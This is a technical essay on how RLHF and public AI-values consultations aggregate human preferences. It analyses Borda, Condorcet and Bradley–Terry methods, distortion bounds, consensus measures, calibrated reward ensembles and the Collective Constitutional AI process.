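Training magnifies sampling error in the same way. With 1,000 judgments, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.04 to 0.20. At $\beta = 50$, the odds would be nine to one against A at the low end and 27,000 to one in its favour at the high end. Real reward models may start from gaps far larger than 0.08. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on aggregated labels. On pairs that most MultiPref annotators called a tie, it gave its preferred answer an average 66% chance of winning. At $\beta = 10$, a 66% chance would become odds of about 760 to one.

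When the margin is thin, a small change in the options can also have a large effect. A's total of 0.52 wins is only 0.04 ahead of B's, so adding one answer reverses the order if B beats that answer five percentage points more often than A does. For example, if A beats the new answer 70% of the time and B beats it 75% of the time, the totals become 1.22 for A and 1.23 for B. If A had started with 60% support, B would have needed an advantage of more than 20 points against the new answer.

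A single strategic ballot can change the winner under Borda. Suppose 100 participants rank ten options, all of them put A and B in the top two places, and 52 put A first. A then leads B by 4 Borda points. If one of B's supporters moves A from second place to last, A loses 8 points and B wins. Under a Condorcet method, that ballot would not affect the contest between A and B, but the result would reverse if three of A's supporters came to prefer B. If 60 participants put A first, B would need three supporters to rank A last under Borda, or eleven of A's supporters to change their minds under a Condorcet method.

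### The strength of a preference

The harm done by following a majority depends on how much people mind the result as well as how many are outvoted, so a close vote can do less harm than a clear one. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 60% of people approve of an abortion policy and the same share approve of a traffic policy. On a finer scale, answers about abortion might cluster at the two extremes while those about traffic stay near the middle.

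In principle, the Bradley–Terry model offers a way round this, because people with weak preferences choose less consistently. If one person judged the same pair many times, we could infer the gap between their rewards for the two answers from how often they chose each one. Pooling choices across people destroys this evidence. Procaccia and colleagues prove this using an example with two answers, a and b, and two equally common types of annotator. Everyone's reward for a is 0.

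In the first population, both types give b a reward of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Everyone then picks a with probability $1/(1+2)$, or one third.

In the second population, one type gives b a reward of $\log\kappa$ and the other gives it $\log\frac{\kappa+4}{2\kappa-1}$, where $\kappa$ is a large number. With $\kappa = 1{,}000$, the rewards are about 6.91 and −0.69. The first type picks a 0.1% of the time and the second picks it 66.6% of the time, so the overall share is again one third. But b's average reward is 3.11, more than four times as high as in the first population. With $\kappa = 1{,}000{,}000$, the average would be 6.56 and the share would still be one third, because the first type already picks b almost every time and a stronger preference has almost no effect on its choices.

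According to the theorem, no training algorithm can guarantee a limit on how far its learned rewards will be from the average rewards, even when there are only two types of annotator. This holds even with unlimited data and even if the algorithm is allowed to add a constant to all its scores. As the earlier example of two evenly split populations showed, it may not even be possible to tell from the data which answer is better on average.

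Asking each person more than one question recovers some of the lost information. In the first of Procaccia's populations, an annotator who judged the pair twice, independently, would have an 11% chance of picking a both times. In the second, the chance is 22%, which distinguishes the two populations. But it would still be 22% if $\kappa$ were a million, so very strong preferences would remain hidden. Halpern and colleagues review work showing that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify how preferences vary across a population. Letting people choose the best of three answers can do the same, and the time someone takes to choose may indicate how strongly they feel.

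This also matters for goals other than maximizing the average. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but anyone who wants to spread benefits evenly would choose the first. But half the people prefer each answer, so single comparisons favor neither.

Developers can also ask for ratings. Kagrecha and colleagues had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an eleven-point scale, then tried to predict one half of the group's answers from the other half's. When they reduced the answers to yes or no, a trained predictor did hardly better than averaging with a correction for small samples. With five-point answers, the predictor needed about 44% fewer people to match the averaging method, and with eleven-point answers, 54% fewer. Ratings therefore contain information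 that averaging loses, though one person's 4 may not mean the same as another's.

### Distortion

A developer can't be certain of finding the best answer, so it helps to know how bad the chosen one might be. Voting theorists measure this by distortion, the highest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a rule delivers. A rule with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best achievable average utility.

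Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated it for training on comparisons. They assume that each participant's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and may differ in any way from other people's. A participant with utilities $u(x)$ and $u(y)$ prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$$

where $\eta$ measures how reliably choices follow utilities and is the same for everyone. The number of comparisons is unlimited, but each may come from a different person. For now, training can also move the model as far as it likes from its starting point.

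Under these assumptions, if each participant makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this. For the Borda winner, Gölz and colleagues proved that the worst case is at least about $\eta$ for large $\eta$, and at most $D(\eta)^2$, which grows like $\eta^2/4$. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, nearly closed that gap by proving an upper limit of $2D(\eta)$ for participants who rank all the options. The older limit is still the lower of the two when $\eta$ is below about 3.8.

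| $\eta$ | Chance of picking an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Maximal lottery, worst case | Borda, proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

More reliable choices make the guarantee worse because they reveal less about how much people care. When choices are noisy, someone who barely cares chooses almost at random, so their choices largely cancel out and those of people who care more stand out. As $\eta$ grows, a slight preference comes to produce the same consistent choices as a strong one. In the older theory, which has no noise, Borda and every Condorcet method have infinite distortion.

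A population that reaches the lower bound has the same structure as the college students who needed information about the Pell Grant. For example, with $\eta = 4.6$, about 10.5% of participants value option a at 1 and every other option at 0, while the remaining 89.5% value a at 0 and every other option at 0.05. Every comparison then splits 50:50, including those with a. A rule that uses only comparisons from different people can't distinguish a from the rest, and if there are many options, it probably won't choose a. Option a has an average utility of 0.105 and each of the others has 0.045, a ratio of about 2.3.

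The proof for maximal lotteries is short. Let $L = 1/4$, the slope of the logistic function at zero, and let $\ell = (\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$, its average slope between 0 and $\eta$. Because the curve flattens out, any two utilities between 0 and 1 satisfy

$$\sigma\big(\eta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,(Lu-\ell v)$$

After averaging over participants, $u$ and $v$ are average utilities, and the left side is the share of comparisons won minus one half. A maximal lottery wins at least half its comparisons against any option, including the one with the highest average utility. If $u$ is the lottery's average utility and $v$ is the best option's, the left side is at least zero, so $Lu \ge \ell v$. The best option's average utility is therefore at most $L/\ell = D(\eta)$ times the lottery's.

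The Borda winner may lose to the best option head to head, so the shortcut of comparing the two directly doesn't work. The original proof for Borda instead compared both with the pool of all options. This used the inequality twice, which introduced the factor $L/\ell$ twice.

This advantage doesn't extend to all Condorcet methods. Alipour and Goyal prove that Copeland's rule, like Borda, has a worst case of at most $2D(\eta)$ and at least about $\eta$. They also show that any deterministic rule based on majority margins rounded to a fixed precision has a worst case of at least about $\tfrac58\eta$. A developer who replaces split votes with majority labels would therefore get no better guarantee than from ordinary training. Plurality does much worse than Borda or Copeland, because vote splitting can make its worst case grow with the number of options or exponentially with $\eta$.

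### Worst cases and real ratings

Each bound describes the worst case over all possible populations. In the three-group example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, Borda chose an option with an average utility of 2.8 over one with an average of 6, a ratio of about 2.1, but they picked those utilities to illustrate the problem.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion on actual ratings. Their first study used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The researchers trained each method on one simulated comparison per person, in which the person chose the coffee they had rated higher, and evaluated it on the ratings of people held out from training. These simulated choices had no noise, which corresponds to an infinite $\eta$, and the theory provides no guarantee in that case.

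They calculated distortion separately for overlapping groups, such as people with children or people who work from home, and compared each group's result with the best fixed mixture of coffees for that group. All mixtures had to stay within a set distance of an even mixture. A maximal lottery for the whole population had a distortion of 1.28 in the worst-served group, so that group got 78% of what its best mixture would have given it. When they added noise with $\eta = 4$, the distortion was 1.27.

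Serving all four coffees equally often gave the worst-served group a figure of 1.12, better than the lottery's. The lottery raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing people of different ages and backgrounds. The lottery's figure in that study was 1.36, and using all six answers equally often did much worse, at 1.74, partly because two of them were wrong. A method that gives different groups different mixtures lowered the worst-served group's figure to 1.08 for coffee and 1.07 for the answers.

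These ratios are far below the worst cases, but they come from two small sets of options, one of them with simulated raters. Brodkey and colleagues also didn't include a Borda-like reward model, so we can't tell from these studies how much Borda loses in practice.

Their theory gives a reason to expect modest losses when people mostly agree. Let $W^*$ be a group's average utility under the best fixed mixture, and let $\mathrm{Res}$ be how much more its members would get on average if each received their own favourite. A maximal lottery for the group then delivers at least

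$$W^* - \big(D(\eta)-1\big)\,\mathrm{Res}$$

For example, suppose the best mixture is worth 0.75 and people's own favourites would be worth 0.80. At $\eta = 4.6$, the lottery is worth at least 0.68, so its distortion is at most 1.10 instead of 2.34. If everyone has the same favourite, $\mathrm{Res}$ is zero and the lottery loses nothing relative to the best mixture. Disagreement about the options below first place doesn't weaken this guarantee, although Kendall's $W$ and the agreement index would both count it.

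### Staying close to the starting model

When training includes the KL penalty, Gölz and colleagues use a fairer benchmark: the best model that is no further from the starting model than the result is. Nash learning from human feedback keeps the guarantee of $D(\eta)$ for any starting model and any strength of penalty.

A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model protects people from the extreme odds that thin margins can produce. It also lowers the benchmark, because if the starting model almost never writes the best answer, no model close to it will write that answer often. A distortion near 1 may therefore be weak evidence that the result is close to what people want.

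For ordinary RLHF, limiting the distance can make the worst case much worse, growing exponentially with $\eta$. An example with $\eta = 10$ shows why:

| Participants | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,997 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose c appears in the comparison data 10,000 times as often as a or b. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often they beat c. Nearly everyone picks c over both, but the three dissenters reliably pick b over c, which gives b a slightly higher win rate than a. This would do no harm if training could move the model any distance from its starting point, because it would choose c. But if that distance is limited, and the starting model writes a and b equally often and virtually never writes c, training can't make c common within that limit. It instead shifts the model from a to b, even though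 b's average utility is 0.0003 and a's is 0.1.

This failure occurs only when the answers people compared differ severely from the answers the starting model writes. Developers who collect comparisons on their own model's answers avoid most of this mismatch, but those who reuse comparisons of other models' answers may not. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad RLHF can be when both sets of answers come from the same distribution, though the known lower bound of about $\eta$ still applies.

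If the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently and some answers tend to appear together, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited for any fixed $\eta$. Gölz and colleagues raise this as a concern for Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, because it fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

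## Does a high average rank mean that people agree?

An option can have the best average rank even though many participants put it last. This conflicts with a common view of the Borda count as a rule that finds compromises. The survey by Halpern and colleagues, for example, calls its winner the "consensus or compromise response" and says that Borda ranks polarizing answers lower. To test this, suppose participants rank five options:

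- 60% rank X, A, M, B, C.
- 40% rank B, C, M, A, X.

| Option | Place for the 60% | Place for the 40% | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2.8 |
| M | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 3.8 |

X wins under Borda, although 40% of participants put it last. M, which everyone puts third, comes fourth. Plurality and all Condorcet methods would also elect X rather than M, because 60% of participants prefer X to every other option. If the 60% group shrank to 55%, Borda would elect B, which 45% would put first and 55% fourth.

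M can't win, however the voters are split between these two camps. The ranks on a five-option ballot average 3, so unless all the options tie, at least one has an average rank better than 3. An option that everyone ranks exactly in the middle therefore never wins outright.

### When Borda does find the compromise

Suppose a share $d$ of participants puts a polarizing option last and everyone else puts it first, while everyone puts a compromise in place $k$ out of $m$. The compromise has the better average rank when

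$$\frac{k-1}{m-1} < d$$

The left side measures how far down the ballot the compromise is, from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom. M is halfway down, and only 40% put X last, so M loses to X. If everyone moved M up to second place, M would be a quarter of the way down and would win with an average rank of 2. Condorcet methods would still elect X. So Borda is better at finding a compromise when the compromise is near the top of everyone's ballot.

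The result also depends on what else is on the list. Suppose someone adds two weaker versions of M, and everyone ranks them directly below it. M is now third out of seven and beats X, with an average rank of 3.0 to X's 3.4, even though nobody has changed their mind about X or M. If participants couldn't tell the three versions apart, M wouldn't gain this advantage and X would still win.

Just under half of participants can rank a Borda winner last, so the claim that no group strongly objects to the winner is also too strong. An option that more than half rank last can't win, because its average rank would be worse than the middle of the ballot.

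A very high average rank does imply agreement. Rank variance is the average squared distance between the place each participant gives an option and that option's average rank. If the average rank is $\bar r$, the rank variance is at most

$$(\bar r-1)(m-\bar r)$$

X's rank variance equals this limit, 1.6 × 2.4 = 3.84, so participants disagree about X as much as its average rank allows. An option with an average rank of 1.1 out of five would have a limit of only 0.39, but an option can win a Borda count with a much worse average.

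### Different populations with the same comparisons

A developer who has only comparisons pooled over participants can't tell whether the winner is a consensus choice. Suppose a second population judges the same five options. A fifth of its members rank X, A, M, B, C. The others rank the options in random order, except that they always put C directly after B.

| | Two camps | Mostly random |
|---|---|---|
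| Average rank of X | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Participants who put X last | 40% | 20% |
| Average rank of M | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Participants who put M first or last | 0% | 40% |

Every pairwise share is the same in both populations. For example, in the second population the consistent fifth and half of the others prefer X to M, which again makes 60%. Borda, Condorcet methods and reward-model training therefore produce the same results for both, although all participants put M third in the first population and only about 33% do in the second.

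The same is true of the smaller example from Ouaguenouni and colleagues in the previous section, where participants split evenly on every pair of a, b and c. If half the participants rank a, b, c and half rank c, b, a, everyone puts b second, but if all six orders are equally common, b is equally likely to be first, second or third.

### Why measuring consensus takes three options

Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that pairwise shares are enough to calculate a Borda score, but not rank variance or divisiveness. Those two measures also require choices among three options. Let $p_{ab}$ be the share of participants who prefer $a$ to $b$, and $p_{abc}$ the share who rank $a$ first among $a$, $b$ and $c$. The rank variance of $a$ is

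$$\mathrm{Var}(a)=\sum_{b\ne a}p_{ab}(1-p_{ab})+\sum_{\substack{b,c\ne a\\ b\ne c}}\big(p_{abc}-p_{ab}\,p_{ac}\big)$$

The place of $a$ on a ballot is $m$ minus the number of options it beats there. The first sum contains the variance of each win. The second contains the covariances between wins, which are positive when the same people tend to put $a$ above both $b$ and $c$. Pairwise shares give the size of the group that puts $a$ above each other option, but not how much these groups overlap.

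In the two-camp example, each of X's four wins has a variance of 0.24, for a total of 0.96. The same 60% of participants account for all four wins, so the covariances add another 2.88, and X's rank variance is 3.84. M's four variances also add up to 0.96. But the people who put M above B and C are exactly those who put it below X and A, so the covariances add up to −0.96 and M's rank variance is zero.

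Divisiveness starts by splitting participants according to whether they prefer $a$ to some rival $b$. It takes the difference between the average Borda points that the two groups give $a$, then averages these differences over all rivals. In terms of shares, it is

$$\mathrm{Div}(a)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b\ne a}\left|1+\sum_{c\ne a,b}\left[p_{abc}\left(\frac{1}{1-p_{ab}}+\frac{1}{p_{ab}}\right)-\frac{p_{ac}}{1-p_{ab}}\right]\right|$$

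X has a divisiveness of 4, the maximum for five options. M has a divisiveness of 0, because both groups always give it the same number of points.

Neither measure shows whether people like an option. If everyone put C last, its rank variance and divisiveness would both be zero. A consensus choice needs a good average rank as well as low disagreement.

### Why the two measures disagree

Ouaguenouni and colleagues compare the measures on one option among fifteen, with the other fourteen in random order.

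| Where participants put the option | Rank variance | Divisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Every place equally often | 18.7 | 5.3 |
| Half first, half last | 49 | 14 |
| 5% first, 95% last | 9.3 | 14 |
| 19% first, 19% last, 62% in the middle | 18.7 | 5.3 |

The measures differ most in the third row. Rank variance is low because 95% of participants rank the option last. Divisiveness is at its maximum because it compares the average views of two groups regardless of their size, so the 5% who rank the option first count as much as the other 95%.

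Which measure a developer chooses depends on what they want to find. Divisiveness can reveal that a small group feels very differently about an answer, which an overall average could easily hide. But a few careless or strategic participants can also make an answer score as extremely divisive.

Colley, Grandi and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation*, add a setting for how much group size matters. They multiply the difference for each rival $b$ by

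$$\big(4\,p_{ab}(1-p_{ab})\big)^{\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=0$, this is ordinary divisiveness. At $\alpha=1$, an even split has full weight and a 5:95 split has a weight of 0.19. The lower weight reduces the third row's divisiveness from 14 to about 2.7, the lowest of the four, which matches the order by rank variance.

One of their examples has ten participants and six options:

- One ranks c, a, d, f, e, b.
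- Four rank b, a, d, f, e, c.
- Five rank b, e, d, f, a, c.

Nine participants put b first and c last, and the tenth does the reverse. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, b and c each have a divisiveness of 1 at $\alpha=0$, compared with 0.49 for a and e. At $\alpha=1$, a and e become the most divisive at 0.41, while b and c fall to 0.36. Half the participants put a second and e fifth or second-to-last, and the other half reverse them, so the disagreement over a and e is milder but involves far more people.

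Neither rank variance nor divisiveness distinguishes the first row of the table from the last, although 62% of participants agree in one and there is no agreement in the other. Ouaguenouni and colleagues show that more detailed measures can distinguish such cases. Skewness, which shows whether the places have a longer tail towards the top or the bottom, requires choices among four options. Kurtosis, which helps distinguish a single cluster of opinion from two opposed ones, requires choices among five. For any number of options per question, there are pairs of populations that can be told apart only by questions with one more option.

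In an online survey about the 2017 French presidential election, Marine Le Pen and Jean-Luc Mélenchon both had high rank variance, but the more detailed measures distinguished between them. The researchers used only data from participants who had ranked all 22 candidates, and they suspect that this group underrepresented Le Pen's supporters.

### Filling the gap with assumptions

Pairwise comparisons are enough to predict choices from larger sets if the developer can assume a particular structure in people's preferences. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings, gives each option a strength. An option's chance of coming first in a set is its strength divided by the set's total strength. The share of people who prefer one option to another determines the ratio of their strengths, and these ratios determine each option's chance of coming first in any larger set.

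Single-peaked preferences have the same property. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie on a line, such as from the shortest answer to the longest, and each participant has a favourite point on it and likes options less the further they are from that point in either direction. If b lies between a and c, the share who rank b first is the share who prefer b to c minus the share who prefer a to b.

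These assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. If participants split evenly between each pair of the options a, b and c, Plackett–Luce implies that a third of them rank b first. Single-peakedness, with b in the middle, implies that they all rank b second. A developer who reports consensus about b from this data is therefore relying on an assumption that the data doesn't establish. Single-peakedness also requires knowing the order of the options on the line, which Ouaguenouni and colleagues say is rarely possible in practice.

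### Group-aware consensus

Another way to look for agreement is to require support from every opinion group. The online deliberation platform Polis asks participants to agree or disagree with short statements, then groups people who vote alike. Its group-aware consensus score multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement. For the same average support, the score is higher when support is more even across groups. Two groups that each give 50% support produce a score of 0.25, while 90% in one and 10% in the other produce 0.09.

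Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, reflects the same idea. The survey by Halpern and colleagues gives it as an example of a goal that favors broad approval over polarizing results. In the previous section's example, the answer worth 2 to everyone scores higher than the one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

The score depends heavily on how people are divided into groups. Suppose 100 people are split into a camp of 60 and a camp of 40. Statement S has the support of 95% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller, or 61 people in total. Statement T has the support of 60% of each camp, or 60 people in total.

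| How the people are grouped | Score for S | Score for T |
|---|---|---|
| By camp | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 |
| Everyone together | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Two groups, each a representative mix of the camps | 0.61 × 0.61 = 0.37 | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 |

T wins easily if the groups match the camps, but otherwise S wins narrowly. Without good grouping, the score favors a large majority as readily as a simple vote count does.

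Small groups can have too much influence. If five of the people who reject T formed a third group, T's score would fall to zero, even though 60 people would still support it. Adding an imaginary supporter and an imaginary opponent to each group avoids zeros, but T would still score only about 0.06. Each extra group also multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1, so scores from different groupings aren't comparable.

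To find the groups, a platform needs a record of which votes came from the same person. Pooled votes on each statement don't contain that information, and neither do pooled comparisons.

### What to ask instead

The easiest improvement may be to record who made each comparison. Suppose one population is split evenly between the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a, while in another all six possible rankings are equally common. Nobody in the first population prefers b to both a and c, but a third of the second does. If 20 participants each compared a with b and b with c, their answers would almost certainly show which population they came from, since the chance of finding nobody who prefers b to both would be about 0.03% in the second population. If every comparison came from a different person, no number of comparisons could distinguish the two populations, because both split evenly on every pair.

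Repeating a comparison with the same participant helps distinguish people who hold opposite views from people who choose almost at random. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that repeats from any one user may be hard to get, even on a platform with a great many comparisons.

Forced choices can also make indifference look like disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether a split vote reflects lasting differences between people, answers that don't fit either choice, or both. If everyone thinks two answers are equally good but has to pick one, the votes may split evenly, just as they would if half the people strongly preferred each answer. Letting people answer "no preference" would help distinguish these cases.

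Developers can also ask people to pick the best of three options, which gives the shares $p_{abc}$ directly. The formulas for rank variance and divisiveness need only these shares and the pairwise ones. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) similarly argues for best-of-three choices, using a model in which people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution. In that model, pairwise choices can't show whether people who like one option tend to like another.

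Asking about triples takes more people or more effort from each. We can use the bounds from Ouaguenouni and colleagues to estimate the cost for ten options, where the developer wants every share to be within five percentage points, with 95% confidence:

| What each participant does | What the developer learns | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two options | All pairwise shares | About 74,000 |
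| Picks the best of three | All three-way shares | About 230,000 |
| Ranks all ten | All three-way shares | About 1,900 |

These bounds are conservative, but they show how much more efficient rankings are. Ranking ten options takes each person about 22 comparisons, so it suits a small panel of committed participants better than casual chatbot users.

Asking for two comparisons and inferring the third saves effort but can bias the results. Suppose half the participants rank a, c, b and half rank b, c, a. Each picks a favorite by comparing two options chosen at random, then comparing the winner with the third. If a participant picks a, we know they prefer a to c. If they pick b, they may never have compared a with c, in which case we can't infer which of those two they prefer. People who rank a first therefore contribute more evidence about a and c, and the estimated share who prefer c to a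 is 25% instead of the true 50%.

Even complete rankings don't show whether participants find an option acceptable. Everyone puts M third, but they might all be happy with their top three options or dislike everything below their first. Participants can show this by placing an approval threshold between the options they would accept and those they wouldn't. If everyone approves of their top three, M has 100% approval, while X has 60%. If everyone approves of only their top two, M has no approval at all. Some rating scales already contain a natural threshold, such as zero on OpenAI's scale for criteria, which ran from −10 to 10.

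### Keeping several reward models

Another approach is to use several scores instead of compressing everyone's preferences into one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small ensemble of weighted reward models. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the total weight of the models that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer one answer, models with 60% of the weight should score it higher.

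On the five colour ballots, two reward models achieve this perfectly. One has 60% of the weight and ranks blue, red, green, and the other has 40% and ranks red, green, blue. The method requires the vote shares, so it can't use data that record only a majority label. It doesn't require the annotators' identities or group memberships.

Halpern and colleagues measure an ensemble's error as the average squared difference between the share of its models that prefer one answer to another and the share of annotators who do. They prove that there is always a small ensemble with low error. If we draw $k$ annotators at random and give each a reward model that matches their preferences, the share of models that prefer an answer has variance $p(1-p)/k$, where $p$ is the share among all annotators. This is at most $1/(4k)$, so some ensemble of 25 models has an error of at most 0.01, however many annotators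 there are.

Finding a good ensemble is harder than proving that one exists. Even for one prompt with known vote shares, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, unless P = NP. The researchers therefore build theirs one model at a time:

1. Train a reward model to match the annotators' vote shares.
2. Calculate how far the current ensemble is from the vote share on each pair.
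3. Train another model on those gaps and add it to the ensemble.
4. Adjust all the weights to reduce the error, then return to step 2.

They tested this on four datasets, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The votes came from human annotators in three datasets and from ten existing reward models in the fourth. The benchmark was the lowest error that any single reward model could achieve if we record only which answer it scores higher. That error is lowest when the model always scores the majority's choice higher, which gives an error of 0.16 on a pair where the votes split 60:40. Ensembles of two to four models beat this benchmark on new prompts in all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

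The benchmark is easier to beat than it may seem, because it ignores the probabilities that a single reward model predicts. Its average error on the five ballots is about 0.11, while the Bradley–Terry fit, which was off by about 18 percentage points on every pair, has an error of only about 0.03. The benchmark is fairer for a language model trained with a weak penalty, because such a model gives the highest-scoring answer almost every time.

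To check that the reward models differed, the researchers had each one rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. The rankings were distinct, though those from the smallest dataset, which covered summarizing Reddit posts, were the most alike. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, the top answers all avoided taking sides, but some emphasized historical evidence and others spiritual value.

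A developer can train a separate language model on each reward model. The system could then show users a range of answers, combine them into one, choose the model that best fits a user's stated preferences, or pick a model at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues say that for highly contested questions, giving a neutral answer may be better than reflecting the population's split.

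A method can keep disagreement visible without finding a compromise. For the ballots with X and M, a calibrated ensemble could give 60% of the weight to a reward model that puts X first and 40% to one that puts B first. If the system picked one of these models at random, users would see X or B but never M.

We also can't tell from calibration on pairs whether people agree about M. If people split evenly on every pair among a, b and c, an ensemble is perfectly calibrated when half its models rank them a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. An ensemble with all six possible rankings in equal proportions is perfectly calibrated too, but a third of its models put b at the top, while none do in the first ensemble. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that overcoming it would require rankings or choices from larger sets of answers.

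## Which rules do public consultations on AI values use?

WeBuildAI, a 2019 project with a food charity in Pittsburgh, explicitly used the Borda count. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each helped build a model of how they would choose who gets a donation. For each donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda count combined the rankings.

More recent exercises have used other rules or haven't named one. In the Habermas Machine study, which was about politics rather than AI, people ranked statements written by a language model, as they might in a consultation on AI values.

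| Exercise | Participants | What they judged | Rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Single statements: agree, disagree or pass | Group-aware consensus | A constitution, which trained a model |
| Habermas Machine | 5,734 UK adults, mostly in groups of five | Four statements, ranked | Schulze | A statement for each group |
| OpenAI's Model Spec consultation | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Four answers per prompt, ranked | Not disclosed | Changes to a document |
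| CoVal | The same 1,000 people, then 982 for a follow-up | Criteria, rated from −10 to 10; then three answers, ranked | Weighted sum of average ratings; average position | A public dataset |

### Copies in votes and in rankings

When people vote on statements one at a time, adding a copy of one statement doesn't change the others' scores. If 80% agree that a model should protect privacy, 80% still agree after someone adds three statements about honesty. When people rank the options instead, adding one can change the order of the others. On the five ballots, adding green put red ahead of blue in the Borda order.

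Copies can still change the result of a vote if the organisers keep a fixed number of statements. Suppose they keep the three most popular, and 90% of voters support a statement about truthfulness, 80% support one about privacy and 75% support one about accessibility. Someone then submits two paraphrases of the truthfulness statement, which get 89% and 88%. The original three scores don't change, but the three statements kept are now all about truthfulness.

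Duplicate statements also use up people's time. If each person votes on only some of the statements, every duplicate takes votes that other statements would have received, so the organisers know less about how much support those other statements have.

### Collective Constitutional AI

To train a model on principles from the public, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, recruited a sample that matched US adults by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They admitted only people who had both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted more spam.

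The researchers wrote 21 initial statements, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". Participants voted on statements through Polis and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, they had 75 principles.

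The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's constitution, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested and did about as well in language and maths. They had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

The process required much more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it "a kind of rule by the majority". Neither group's rate of agreement can exceed 100%, so a statement could score 0.723 only if at least 72% of each group agreed with it. Two opposed statements, one favouring the common good over individual rights and the other favouring individual liberty over collective welfare, both failed. People also agreed with each other on most statements. For the median statement, the shares who agreed and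 disagreed were 75 percentage points apart.

This is good evidence of agreement, but only on general wording. Huang and colleagues point out that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it, and they didn't show participants any examples of a model's behaviour. They also didn't specify how the model should resolve conflicts between principles.

The scores near the cut-off are imprecise too. If participants had spread their votes evenly, each of the 275 statements would have received about 139 votes. A statement with 85% support in both groups would then score 0.72, with a margin of error of about 0.1. Since the median score was 0.70, chance probably decided some of the last places.

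### How copies could affect the constitution

The researchers counted ideas rather than statements, so a copy they recognised couldn't take an extra place in the constitution. They merged similar statements by hand to avoid giving any idea extra weight. Three people did the merging independently and then resolved their disagreements.

However, merging can produce principles that nobody voted on. For example, the researchers combined "AI should be easily understandable" with a statement asking for clear and concise answers. If 85% of people agree with each of two statements, as few as 70% might agree with both, which would be below the cut-off even in a single group.

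Some of the 75 principles still overlap. At least five are about being truthful or factual, while only one is about being creative. Constitutional AI picks a principle at random each time it compares two answers, so it would use those five in about 7% of comparisons and the creativity principle in about 1%. Participants voted on whether to include each principle, but not on how much weight it should get.

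Copies could change the scores of unrelated statements, because Polis uses the same votes to find the opinion groups. Suppose people split evenly over politics and, independently, over whether a chatbot should make small talk. Suppose also that 90% of one political side and 30% of the other support a statement. If the groups follow politics, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. With enough extra statements about small talk, that issue could become the main division in the votes, and the groups would follow it instead. With 60% support in each group, the statement would then score 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, although nobody had changed their mind about it. Moderators removed the most obvious duplicates, but the similar statements that the researchers merged later had probably already influenced the grouping.

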